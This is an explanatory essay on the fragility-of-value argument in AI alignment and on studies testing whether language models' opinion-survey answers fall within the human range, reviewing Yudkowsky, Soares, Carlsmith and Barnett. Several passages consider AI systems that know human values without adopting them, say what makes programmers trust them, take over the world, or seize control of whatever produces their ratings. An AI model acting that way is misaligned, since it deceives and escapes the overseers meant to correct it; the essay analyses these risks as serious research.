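# Human-like survey answers from language models and the fragility-of-value argument

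## What does the fragility-of-value argument claim?

The fragility-of-value argument claims that an artificial intelligence powerful enough to arrange the future around its goals would leave very little that people care about, even if those goals nearly matched human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. Today's language models, which did not exist then, answer opinion questions much as people do, and some writers take this as evidence that the argument, or at least one part of it, fails.

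### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. The thesis does not require the future to look human. Yudkowsky imagines a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures and projects no one alive today could understand, and describes that as the good case. The bad case is a dull future, and the standard example is a universe full of paperclips, made by a machine that ranks every action by the number of paperclips it yields.

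The essay's more telling examples are minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom, meaning the wish not to do the same thing again and again, would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that didn't require its feelings to correspond to something real would feel that it had made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these. A mind with no regard for subjective experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.) He claims only that more than one of these omissions would be fatal, not that every one would be.

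Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind without boredom would not see repetition as a mistake, because it is a mistake only by a standard that includes boredom. He also does not expect boredom to arise by itself in any clever agent. An efficient agent explores for a while to find better options, but most possible agents would then settle on the best option so far and repeat it. On this account, the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

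Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the boredom case in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use it to show that sharing most human desires is not enough once a system can get exactly what it wants and can exclude people from the decision. They do not expect the case itself to happen, because engineers able to give a machine every human value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished its values.

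### Complexity, fragility and reflection

People often confuse the fragility of value with a related idea, the complexity of value. The wiki entry *Complexity of value* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this debate, distinguishes the two. Complexity is the thesis that no short set of rules captures what people care about. On this view, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest computer program that would state them is long. Fragility is the thesis that losing even a small part of those rules could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

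The comparison also shows that a thing can be fragile without being complex. A telephone number is short, but one wrong digit makes it useless. An encyclopaedia is far longer, yet a copy missing fifty of its thousand pages is still nearly as useful as a complete one.

The case for complexity rests mostly on a list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky takes the list from the philosopher William Frankena in *Complexity of value*, an article last revised in 2016. These values do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak machine whose only goal was human happiness might give people some freedom as a means to it, but a powerful one would find better means, such as creating a great number of brains set to maximum happiness. Yudkowsky also argues that most strings of a thousand bytes cannot be described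 much more briefly, because there are far too few short descriptions to cover them all, so we should expect attempts to compress human value into a simple principle to fail. This argument sets only a starting presumption, since human values are not a string picked at random.

The same article illustrates fragility with invented numbers. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. This could happen, for instance, if the missing 50 bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to live the good life. The article describes value as something that "falls off rapidly" as the specification mutates, without limiting the kind of mutation. This seems to go further than the 2009 essay, in which only some omissions were fatal.

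The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sums up the lesson that readers tend to take from Yudkowsky: extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) tends to lead somewhere valueless. Carlsmith's general definition, from the same year, covers any two agents, human or not. Suppose A and B have slightly different values on reflection, meaning the values each would endorse after thinking through its existing ones and resolving their conflicts. Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised very intensely for A's values will, by default, be poor by B's. Strong optimisation here means searching a very large set of possible outcomes for the one that scores highest. The strength matters because agents with similar values would choose much the same things from a limited range of options. The usual reason for expecting their choices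 to diverge beyond that range is called extremal Goodhart. The definition applies in both directions, so an AI would like a future optimised for human values no more than people would like one optimised for the AI's.

Carlsmith separates the fragility claim from the question of whether agents with different outlooks would arrive at the same values if they thought for long enough. Either fragility or convergence could hold without the other. Many starting points could lead to a single value system, even if any two systems that did differ would produce very different futures. Reflection could also leave people with somewhat different values that all produce fairly good futures. The common reassurance that a wise enough machine would come round to our view therefore assumes convergence and doesn't address fragility. Carlsmith calls robust convergence, even among humans, a "strong, convenient,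 and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

### Three claims in one argument

When people apply the argument to AI, they combine three claims that need separate evidence.

The specification claim is that human values are too complex to convey to a machine accurately. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an exchange in which programmers ask a machine for worthwhile happiness. The machine proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmers object and give examples, and it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. Developers no longer try to write such definitions by hand, since machines learn from data, but Yudkowsky expected trouble there too, because the data might never include the cases that would settle a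 crucial detail. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, thinks language models have weakened the specification claim.

The sensitivity claim is that small errors in values destroy most of the worth of a strongly optimised future. Caring about free people getting what they want sounds close to right, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a machine with this value might grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for the end of humanity. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that such examples generalise. In the standard examples, somebody writes the values down and leaves one out entirely. Grace guessed that values a machine had learned from data, though still somewhat off, would preserve far more of what matters. She also noted the background assumption that the AI takes over the world quickly and keeps its initial values for ever. If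 people can keep correcting it, a small error does less harm.

The adoption claim is that a system may know human values well and still pursue something else, just as a con artist can know exactly what a victim values without sharing those values. Yudkowsky therefore warned that a machine that gives correct moral answers from no visible source is much more likely to have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it than to have found some simple core of morality.

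Writers disagree about how much human training data helps AIs adopt human values. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that a system can know a concept without being moved by it, but thinks the data makes a real difference. Models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so those concepts can structure the motivations that develop later. Natural selection couldn't shape human motivations around the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because humans had no such concept until recently. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, another page of the supplement, agree that the data helps but think the effect is too small to matter. They write that monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the whole of Shakespeare, and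 still have no hope of doing it. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because the dispute is about how long the odds are.

A machine can end up with the wrong values because its makers fail to convey the right ones (specification) or because it learns the right ones but pursues others (adoption). Sensitivity concerns how far wrong its values can be before the result is disastrous. A machine that understood human values perfectly would therefore refute the specification claim but not the adoption claim. If machines reliably adopted whatever values they learned, a small error in those values could still be disastrous. And a proof that small errors are harmless would not show that a machine with goals far from human ones is safe.

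The argument also depends on a premise about power. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, superintelligent systems will be in a position to take over the world and then optimise it hard for whatever they most want. He accepts that optimising hard for long-term outcomes would leave the world nearly worthless if the systems' values were not exactly right. But he denies that developers have to build systems fit to run the future. In his view, they need systems that follow instructions safely and turn down chances to go rogue, which leaves much more room for error.

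### Why language models sound human

The way developers train language models makes human-sounding answers likely from the start. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe two stages of training in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. Predicting well requires some understanding of the people in the text. To continue a story about a man asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, the model has to represent what both of them want. In post-training, developers give the model conversations between a user and an assistant, and reinforce helpful and accurate replies over harmful or false ones. Some developers also write down what character they want the model to have. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its principles for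 the model Claude, Anthropic says it wants an ethical agent whom people from many moral traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, an opinion survey is close to the ideal setting for a human-sounding answer, because the model has learned from an enormous record of people giving their opinions and its developers have then favoured the thoughtful ones. Models can also talk like people when it makes no sense to do so. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not treat good answers as proof of good values. It acknowledges in its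 constitution that training may have left current models with flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it.

### The argument from surveys

The argument that human-like answers tell against fragility can be put in three steps.

1. Language models' answers to opinion questions fall within the human range, the region that the answers of real respondents cover.
2. So the models' values differ from ours no more than people's values differ from one another.
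3. So the errors in the models' values are of a tolerable size, and a powerful system with those values would not produce a nearly worthless future.

Moving to step 2 means inferring a model's values from its answers. This works only if the model's expressed values, the ones it states when asked, match the ones that guide what it does, and the adoption claim casts doubt on that match. Moving to step 3 means rejecting the sensitivity claim for differences as large as those between people. A survey of models can't justify that rejection. The justification is presumably that a future built on a stranger's values would still hold a good deal worth having.

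The main objection is that survey questions cover familiar, low-stakes matters, while the fragility argument is about unfamiliar choices and strongly optimised outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that good behaviour in training, however humane it looks, is fairly weak evidence of what a smarter system would do with "an enormously wider option space".

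## Do language models' survey answers fall inside the human range?

The survey argument starts from the premise that models' answers to opinion questions fall within the human range. A model can be inside that range on one meaning of the phrase and outside it on another. Most published comparisons are between a model and a whole country or demographic group. But the argument's next step is that models differ from us no more than people differ from one another, which should be tested by comparing models with individual people.

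### From a survey question to a distance

*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides surveying a model into four stages: writing the prompt, running the model, extracting an answer and scoring it. Researchers have made different choices at every stage, which affect the results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version of this procedure that later studies have reused.

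The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question from an opinion poll as text, with a letter for each option. One question asks how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence. The options run from "a great deal" (A) to "not at all" (D), and E is a refusal. The prompt stops where the answer should come, and the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The researchers use only the letters' probabilities. They handle refusals separately and rescale the probabilities of the other options to add up to 1.

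The probabilities come out as logarithms. In the researchers' example, OpenAI's model text-davinci-003, told to answer as a Democrat, gave −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B and less than −13 for C and D. These convert to the model's opinion distribution, which is about 55% for A, 45% for B and almost nothing for the others. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for groups that the poll reached too often or too rarely.

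Other researchers read the answer a model writes, or ask the model to write out the percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) chose written percentages in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, partly because a model's internal probabilities tend to be much more lopsided than real public opinion.

The remaining step is to measure how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 40% of the public choose A, 30% choose B, 20% choose C and 10% choose D. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort it would take to turn the model's distribution into the public's, where effort means the share of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Here the distance is 0.55. Because it counts steps, this measure puts "a fair amount" closer to "a great deal" than to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues convert it into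 a score from 0 to 1, which they call alignment:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the distance and N is the number of options. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, so the model in the example scores 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. The researchers average the score over all questions.

No member of this invented public could score as high as the model. A person picks one option, and even the best choice, B, earns only 0.73 because most of the public chose something else. The model scores higher by spreading its probability over two options. This kind of score compares a model with a population, so it is little evidence of whether the model resembles a person.

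The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), one Llama model's answers were closer to Americans' answers by mean squared difference when the model sampled at random than when it always gave the most likely answer (0.073 against 0.098). By Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, the sampled answers were further away (2.99 against 1.71).

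### Three ways to be inside the range

A claim that a model's answers are within the human range could mean any of the following.

- Per question: each answer, or each score on a scale, is one that people give.
- Per group: the distance between the model and a human population is no larger than the distances between human groups, such as countries.
- Whole profile: the model's answers, taken together, form a combination like those found in real people.

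The per-question reading is very easy to satisfy. If some respondents choose each of a question's four options, any option a model picks is inside the human range. Open questions give a model more room to fall outside it, but when *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of categories such as fruit, 92% of the models' favourite answers were ones that some person had also given. The models did, however, concentrate on far fewer answers than people did.

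A stricter test is whether each score lies in the middle of the human distribution. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models with 603,322 people on personality traits, using the range that covers the central 95% of individuals for each trait. Many real people would fail this test if they had to pass it on every scale. With ten independent scales, only about 60% of people (0.95¹⁰) would pass.

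A model's whole profile can also be unusual even when no single score is. For example, a model might score 1.5 standard deviations from the human mean on each of ten independent scales. If human scores are normally distributed, about 13% of people are at least that far from the mean on any one scale. Adding the squares of the ten distances measures how far the whole profile is from the human mean. The model's total is 10 × 1.5², or 22.5. The average total for a person is 10, and only about 1.3% of people would exceed 22.5.

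Real survey scales are rarely independent. People who value tradition also tend to value conformity, for example, and adding up the squares as if the scales were unrelated then gives the wrong answer. The usual correction is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's list of scores, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is a table of how much people vary on each scale and how the scales vary together. The less people vary in a given direction, the more weight the formula gives to a departure from the average in that direction.

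The correction can be large. Suppose that every pair of the ten scales has a correlation of 0.3. If the model is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on all ten, d² drops from 22.5 to about 6.1, and four people in five would be further from the average than the model. This is because when scales rise and fall together, being somewhat high on everything is a common way to differ from the average. But if the model is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on five scales and 1.5 below on the other five, d² rises to about 32, and only around one person in 2,600 would be further out.

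*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses this measure to compare models with 1,282 Norwegians on five broad moral concerns. The measure suits the survey argument better than most, because Σ comes from differences between individuals. But it measures distance from an average, so a model that matched the human mean on every scale would get a perfect score, even though hardly anyone is average in every respect. With ten independent scales, fewer than one person in 5,000 would have a d² below 1.

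### Comparisons with groups

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models that are now several generations old. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any of the models was. Averaged over all topics, most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The newer models, which developers had tuned with human feedback, were further from the public than older ones trained only to predict text.

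These models were outside the human range on the per-group reading, but a single person would probably have failed the same test. A group has an advantage because its answers contain the variety of many people, and its members are also part of the public the researchers compare it with. For most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which is how an individual answers a survey. Its answers tended to match the most common views among liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues rightly object that this makes the model a caricature of those groups, but it could still resemble some of their members.

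Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to 66 countries and regions with the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They asked eight models 144 of its questions and used the same alignment score. GPT-5 did best, averaging 0.86 across countries. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from about 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar to 0.90 for the United States. Models usually matched a country's answers more closely when the prompt was in that country's language.

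The researchers also tested whether a model's answers were closer to each country's than the pooled average of all the countries was. For most countries they were not, and three of the models did not beat the pooled average for any country. This is a demanding benchmark, because the pooled average includes each country's own answers. Some real countries are also far from the rest, such as New Zealand, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland, which had low scores with most other places. A model could therefore do worse than the pooled average and still be no further from most countries than some real countries are.

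Using these scores as evidence about a model's values has a more basic problem. The prompt calls for percentages based on "your understanding of how humans may respond", so a high score shows that the model predicts people's responses well. It could do that whatever its own values were.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, and its result is the least favorable to the premise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 242 items from the World Values Survey to 106 models and compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 human respondents. They converted all the answers into scores on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include power, stimulation, tradition and security. They treated each model and each country as a cloud of points in a ten-dimensional space and computed the distances between clouds.

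Their measure is a relative of the Wasserstein distance described above. Its square is the sum of two parts:

W² = (distance between the two means)² + (difference in spread)

The two most different countries are 0.484 apart, and most of the models are further than that from even the country they most resemble. About 91.9% of the squared gap comes from the difference in means, so the narrow spread of the models' answers explains little of it. A typical model's average answers differ from those of every country, so the gap can't be explained, as text-davinci-003's might be, by the model answering like one person rather than a crowd.

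### Comparisons with individuals

A model's answers can be further out than any country's average and still fall within the range of individual people's answers. Averaging over a thousand or more respondents removes most of the differences between them, so countries lie much closer together than their inhabitants do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the average distance between two people is 0.527, which is more than the 0.484 between the two most different countries.

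The paper is inconsistent about whether the models fall inside the human range. One figure's heading puts them within human value space, its caption puts them at the edge, and the main text puts them outside the range of observed human diversity. Part of the confusion comes from how the researchers define the edge. They sort respondents into five types, and most of the leading models come closest to the rarest and most extreme type, the "Dynamic Challenger", which combines high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers describe this type as lying outside the natural range of human values, but 10.5% of their own respondents belong to it, so it is plainly part of the human range.

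The paper gives the distance of each type and of selected models from the global human mean, and these distances are more informative than the labels.

| | Distance from the global human mean |
|---|---|
| Most common human type (37.1% of respondents) | 0.171 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 0.505 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.684 |
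| Most extreme human type (10.5% of respondents) | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Six of the models are closer to the human mean than the centre of the most extreme type is. The members of that type are, on average, at least as far from the mean as their centre, so many people must be further from it than these six models are. The claim that models lie outside human diversity therefore looks wrong for these six, at least by distance alone.

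It may well be right for the other models listed. The paper expresses each model's distance from the mean as a percentage above or below 0.527, but 0.527 is the distance between two people. Two people are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the mean, because both differ from it, so an ordinary person should be about 0.37 from the mean. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 is more than one and a half times as far from the mean as an ordinary person, GPT-5 more than two and a half times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times. The paper doesn't give the share of respondents who are further from the mean than each model, which is what we would most like to know.

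Even that share would not show whether the models' answers fall inside the human range, because it is based on plain distances that ignore correlations between the ten values. A model could be as far from the mean as many people are, but in a direction in which no person differs from it. The researchers' maps do not help much either. They use UMAP to flatten ten dimensions into two, which keeps near neighbours together well but does not preserve larger distances, so a gap between models and people may be much wider or narrower in the original space than on the map.

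The models and the people may also not have taken quite the same test. The people answered an ordinary questionnaire, while the models answered each item in 625 invented situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. Some of the shift could be a response to those situations. Language models, rather than psychologists, decided which of the ten values each item measures, and some of their decisions are odd. For example, all five of these models counted the importance of friends as a sign of both stimulation and conformity.

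The paper's formulas also score people and models differently. A person's score on a value is a simple average over the relevant items, while a model's score is a sum in which some items count negatively. The reported distances are too small for raw sums, so the researchers must have rescaled them somehow. But if negative items counted differently for models and people, that alone could shift a mean. Nearly all of the reported gap is a difference in means, so I would not put much weight on its exact size.

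*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the models fall inside the human range. The researchers recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel advice, and chose the reply they liked best. The researchers had prepared the replies to differ along known dimensions of human values. Two of these come from earlier analyses of the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Scores on the first dimension run from 0, for a person who always chose the traditional reply, to 1, for a person who always chose the secular one.

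The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, let them reply freely, and had another model judge where each reply fell. People in every country were spread over all four combinations of the two dimensions, with most near the middle. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter. The researchers report that the models match only 41% of human preference scores, which is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension.

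The paper presents the result as a failure to represent most people, which is right for its purpose. For the survey argument, the result is closer to a success, because the corner of the human range that the models occupy also contains a great many people. The comparison has limits. It covers only two dimensions, and the ten-scale example shows how much can go wrong when there are more. It also exaggerates human variety somewhat, because each person's score rests on only a handful of choices per dimension and so includes a good deal of chance, while a model's score averages over the whole set of requests. Finally, it compares the replies people like to receive with the replies models give, rather than comparing the opinions of people and models.

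Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, come closer to comparing whole profiles. They measured how similar the pattern of each respondent's full list of ratings was to each model's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same pattern. All 20 models they tested, half of them Chinese, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Across the languages and national roles they tried, the average similarity between a model and a person was about 0.21 on a questionnaire about moral concerns and 0.43 on questions about which actions are justifiable.

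People are not very similar to one another either, so a low similarity between a model and a person counts against the premise only if two people would usually score higher. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

Combinations of opinions may be a better place to look for something unusual. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers aligned with different groups on different topics, a pattern they call a patchwork. Even the models that leaned liberal overall matched conservatives on religion. Each of these opinions is common among people, but the per-question and per-group comparisons would not reveal whether anyone holds all of them together. The researchers point out that people's opinions can be a patchwork too.

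### Which reading does the argument need?

The premise is true on the per-question reading, but it would be true of almost any system that could fill in the survey. It is mostly false on the per-group reading, both for the 2023 models and for most of the 106 models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because many individual people would also fail the per-group test, and nobody concludes that their values are inhuman.

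The survey argument requires the whole-profile reading, because its next step is about how much people differ from one another. On that reading, the premise is plausible for some models, including the two Claude models in the table, and doubtful for those at least twice as far from the human mean as an ordinary person. A defender of the argument could instead use a weaker premise, that models' answers are in or near the human range. This fits the evidence better, but it makes the argument depend more on the claim that modest differences in values are safe, which contradicts the sensitivity claim.

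## Why might human-like answers count against the argument?

Human-like answers bear most directly on the specification claim, which says that human values are too complex to convey to a machine accurately. Matthew Barnett made a detailed case against this claim in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. His evidence was that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant by an instruction, even when their literal words allowed something absurd. People mostly agree about such cases, and he did not rely on opinion surveys, so his argument is little weakened by the fact that many models' answers are unusually far from the average survey respondent's.

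Barnett discusses what Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, called the value identification problem, which is how to pinpoint for an advanced AI which outcomes are valuable. A full solution would be a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett argues that MIRI's writers expected such a function to be hard to build. He thinks this part of the problem is easier than they said, because GPT-4 already came close to being such a function.

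### The burning building

The dispute keeps returning to a story from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless an outcome you have specified occurs, so from your point of view the outcome just happens. You can also score outcomes, giving better ones a lower chance of a reset, and the pump then tends to produce one close to the highest available score. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother for it to match and set the score to rise with her distance from the centre of the building.

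The gas main explodes and hurls your mother's body into the sky, and this outcome gets a high score. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding exceptions, but each rules out only one of the physically possible ways to get a high score. The score leaves out nearly everything you want. You want your mother to be alive, unhurt, not terrified, and still in touch with her family. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. You wouldn't trade another person's life for hers, but you might be less sure about a convicted murderer's. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

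A language model can supply much of what the score leaves out without anyone listing the exceptions one by one, at least if someone describes the scene in words. In a 2024 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky accepts for the sake of argument that models can distinguish being outside the building from being safely outside it.

### What had MIRI said would be hard?

Barnett's argument is partly historical, and early texts give it a good deal of support. In an early version of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, "but the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". In the 2016 version, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". An article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI alignment, says that building a machine that does the right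 thing is foreseeably hard "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

In a 2017 talk, Soares also discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the machine then pursues what the process produces.

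Soares thinks Barnett has misread him. He points out that the abstract of the same paper says a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. One defence of the cauldron example is similar. On this account, the example was about how hard it is to rank all possible states of the world so that the top-ranked state contains a full cauldron and no disaster, and never about a machine that misunderstands the word "fill".

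The most natural reading of these texts is that MIRI thought both parts were hard, which is all Barnett needs. But its writers did not think the parts were equally hard. Soares has guessed that being able to aim a machine at any chosen target, as opposed to choosing the target, is at least 80% of the problem. If he is right, most of the difficulty would remain even if Barnett were entirely right about value identification.

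### A judgement that people can consult

The standard reply to Barnett is that knowing what people value is not the same as caring about it. Barnett agrees, and says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that it does more than understand them. A machine that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, which would make its understanding useless as a specification. But anyone can ask GPT-4 which of two outcomes is better and get an answer that people can check. The reply therefore defends the adoption claim, not the specification claim that Barnett is attacking.

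He adds that people misremember the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which comes from an older essay on the subject. The genie in that essay cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it but not about what they meant by it, so a better function would have helped.

Suppose you could connect a language model to the Outcome Pump and use its rating in place of distance from the building. In the original story, the pump is in a sense already connected to a judge with a complete set of human values, because you have an Emergency Regret Button, and any outcome in which you press it gets a huge penalty. The button doesn't help, because a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. You would regret this outcome, but the penalty doesn't apply because you never press the button.

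A language model's rating would improve on this, because the model could score the whole outcome, including the beam, before it happened. But it would be scoring a description, and a pump that searched for the highest-rated description might find one that the model rates far too highly. The optimistic LessWrong essay *alignment is proven tractable* acknowledges some of this weakness. It says that language models have brought more improvement in value-loading, the task of getting values into a machine, than in any other area, but concedes that deliberate tricks easily get past their alignment. It also concedes that models without long-term memory are the easiest version of the problem, since they only have to behave well until the conversation ends.

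### Is human-level judgement good enough?

Soares at first found it hard to see what Barnett was claiming, but eventually took him to be arguing that, because models answer ethical questions well without special effort, values must be fairly easy to extract from human data and more like the concept of diamond than like random noise. Barnett accepted this as the closest summary.

Soares's answer was that ethical questions test the wrong ability. Knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre is easier than singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that still pick out good outcomes when a very powerful system optimizes for them as far as it can. Soares is concerned with the values people would hold on reflection, and he isn't asking for a superhuman ethicist. He thinks a person's answers to dilemmas show their present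 judgements but contain little of what would let them work out, with enough time, which futures are good. That depends on how people reflect, how they settle conflicts between their desires, and how they adapt when their picture of the world changes.

Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, which in his experience followed moral nuances well beyond the ambulance case. He argued that ordinary people can presumably single out the concepts Soares had in mind, and that GPT-4 can do so nearly as well as they can. He asked Soares to make a concrete prediction about something humans can do that language models will not be able to do by, say, 2028.

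Soares rejected the premise because he doesn't think ordinary people can single out such concepts either, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. When Barnett pressed him on whether anyone can, Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a way to find out what is valuable instead of describing it themselves.

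Soares then made a prediction about models trained only on text from before 1991, or on text that excludes everything written by the community that discusses these problems. He did not expect the next generation of models, trained this way, to arrive at anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

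The prediction is concrete, but it isn't what Barnett asked for. Hardly anyone has devised such a proposal unaided, so nearly all humans would fail the test too. Passing would show that a model can think originally about a difficult problem, but its judgements might still go wrong under strong optimisation. Soares himself said the test was only tangentially a measure of the relevant ability. The exchange ended without a test that both sides would accept.

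The remaining disagreement is about standards. Barnett thinks human-level judgement is the right standard. The wishes essay refers to describing the judgements "you would make", which sounds like an ordinary person's judgements. Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means it is difficult to build a powerful machine that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not that perfection is difficult.

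Barnett's case is strongest for machines with limited tasks. According to another Arbital article, telling a machine to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm might be easier than conveying all of human value, but still difficult. The article says that aiming for a limited machine might reduce the overall problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Language models now interpret many requests of this kind sensibly, which fairly counts as progress on something MIRI expected to be hard. Soares's higher standard is harder to dismiss for a machine that would shape the whole future, because nobody has been able to check ordinary moral judgement against outcomes on that scale.

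### How many bits, and where do they have to go?

In his 2024 comment, Yudkowsky writes that the wishes essay is about how much information a system's preferences must contain before the system can safely have enormous power. It was never about whether a superintelligence would understand people, he says, which is why the story features an Outcome Pump and not an AI. He puts the amount of information needed between a hundred and a billion bits and uses 13,333 as an example. He adds that, for the essay's purposes, putting those bits into the system could be as easy as having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

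If supplying the information might be that easy, the essay by itself shows only that there is a lot to specify about human values, not that they are hard to specify. Yudkowsky's larger argument is that getting anything at all into a machine's preferences is difficult, and that complexity makes it harder. Barnett replies that he never called the story false and said only that people used it to explain why alignment is hard. He argues that if complexity makes it harder to get a machine to care about human values, a usable function for those values should make it easier, because the machine would only have to care about the function.

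Kolmogorov complexity helps to show what he means. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, V, and K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that does so when a language model, M, is already available. K(V) could be tens of thousands of bits while K(V | M) is tiny, because the second program only has to query the model about which outcome is better.

One objection is that telling a system to ask a language model what is good takes very few words, but so does telling it to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model can read all the relevant material and judge millions of options, while a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision. But the objection is partly right, since developers have always been able to ask people what is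 good.

A more serious problem is that the short program specifies the model's version of V, which we can call V′, rather than V itself. Soares similarly warns that small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could grow into large differences in what a superintelligence pursues. Whether V′ is close enough to V depends on how much damage a small error does, which is the subject of the sensitivity claim. Barnett's argument may therefore make the specification problem much smaller, but it doesn't show that the remaining error is harmless.

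Yudkowsky also objects on practical grounds that a function has to exist physically somewhere, and that a capable machine might find it easier to seize control of whatever produces the ratings than to earn good ones. Barnett is more hopeful that people could keep control of the ratings, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one and simpler tools could help with the checking.

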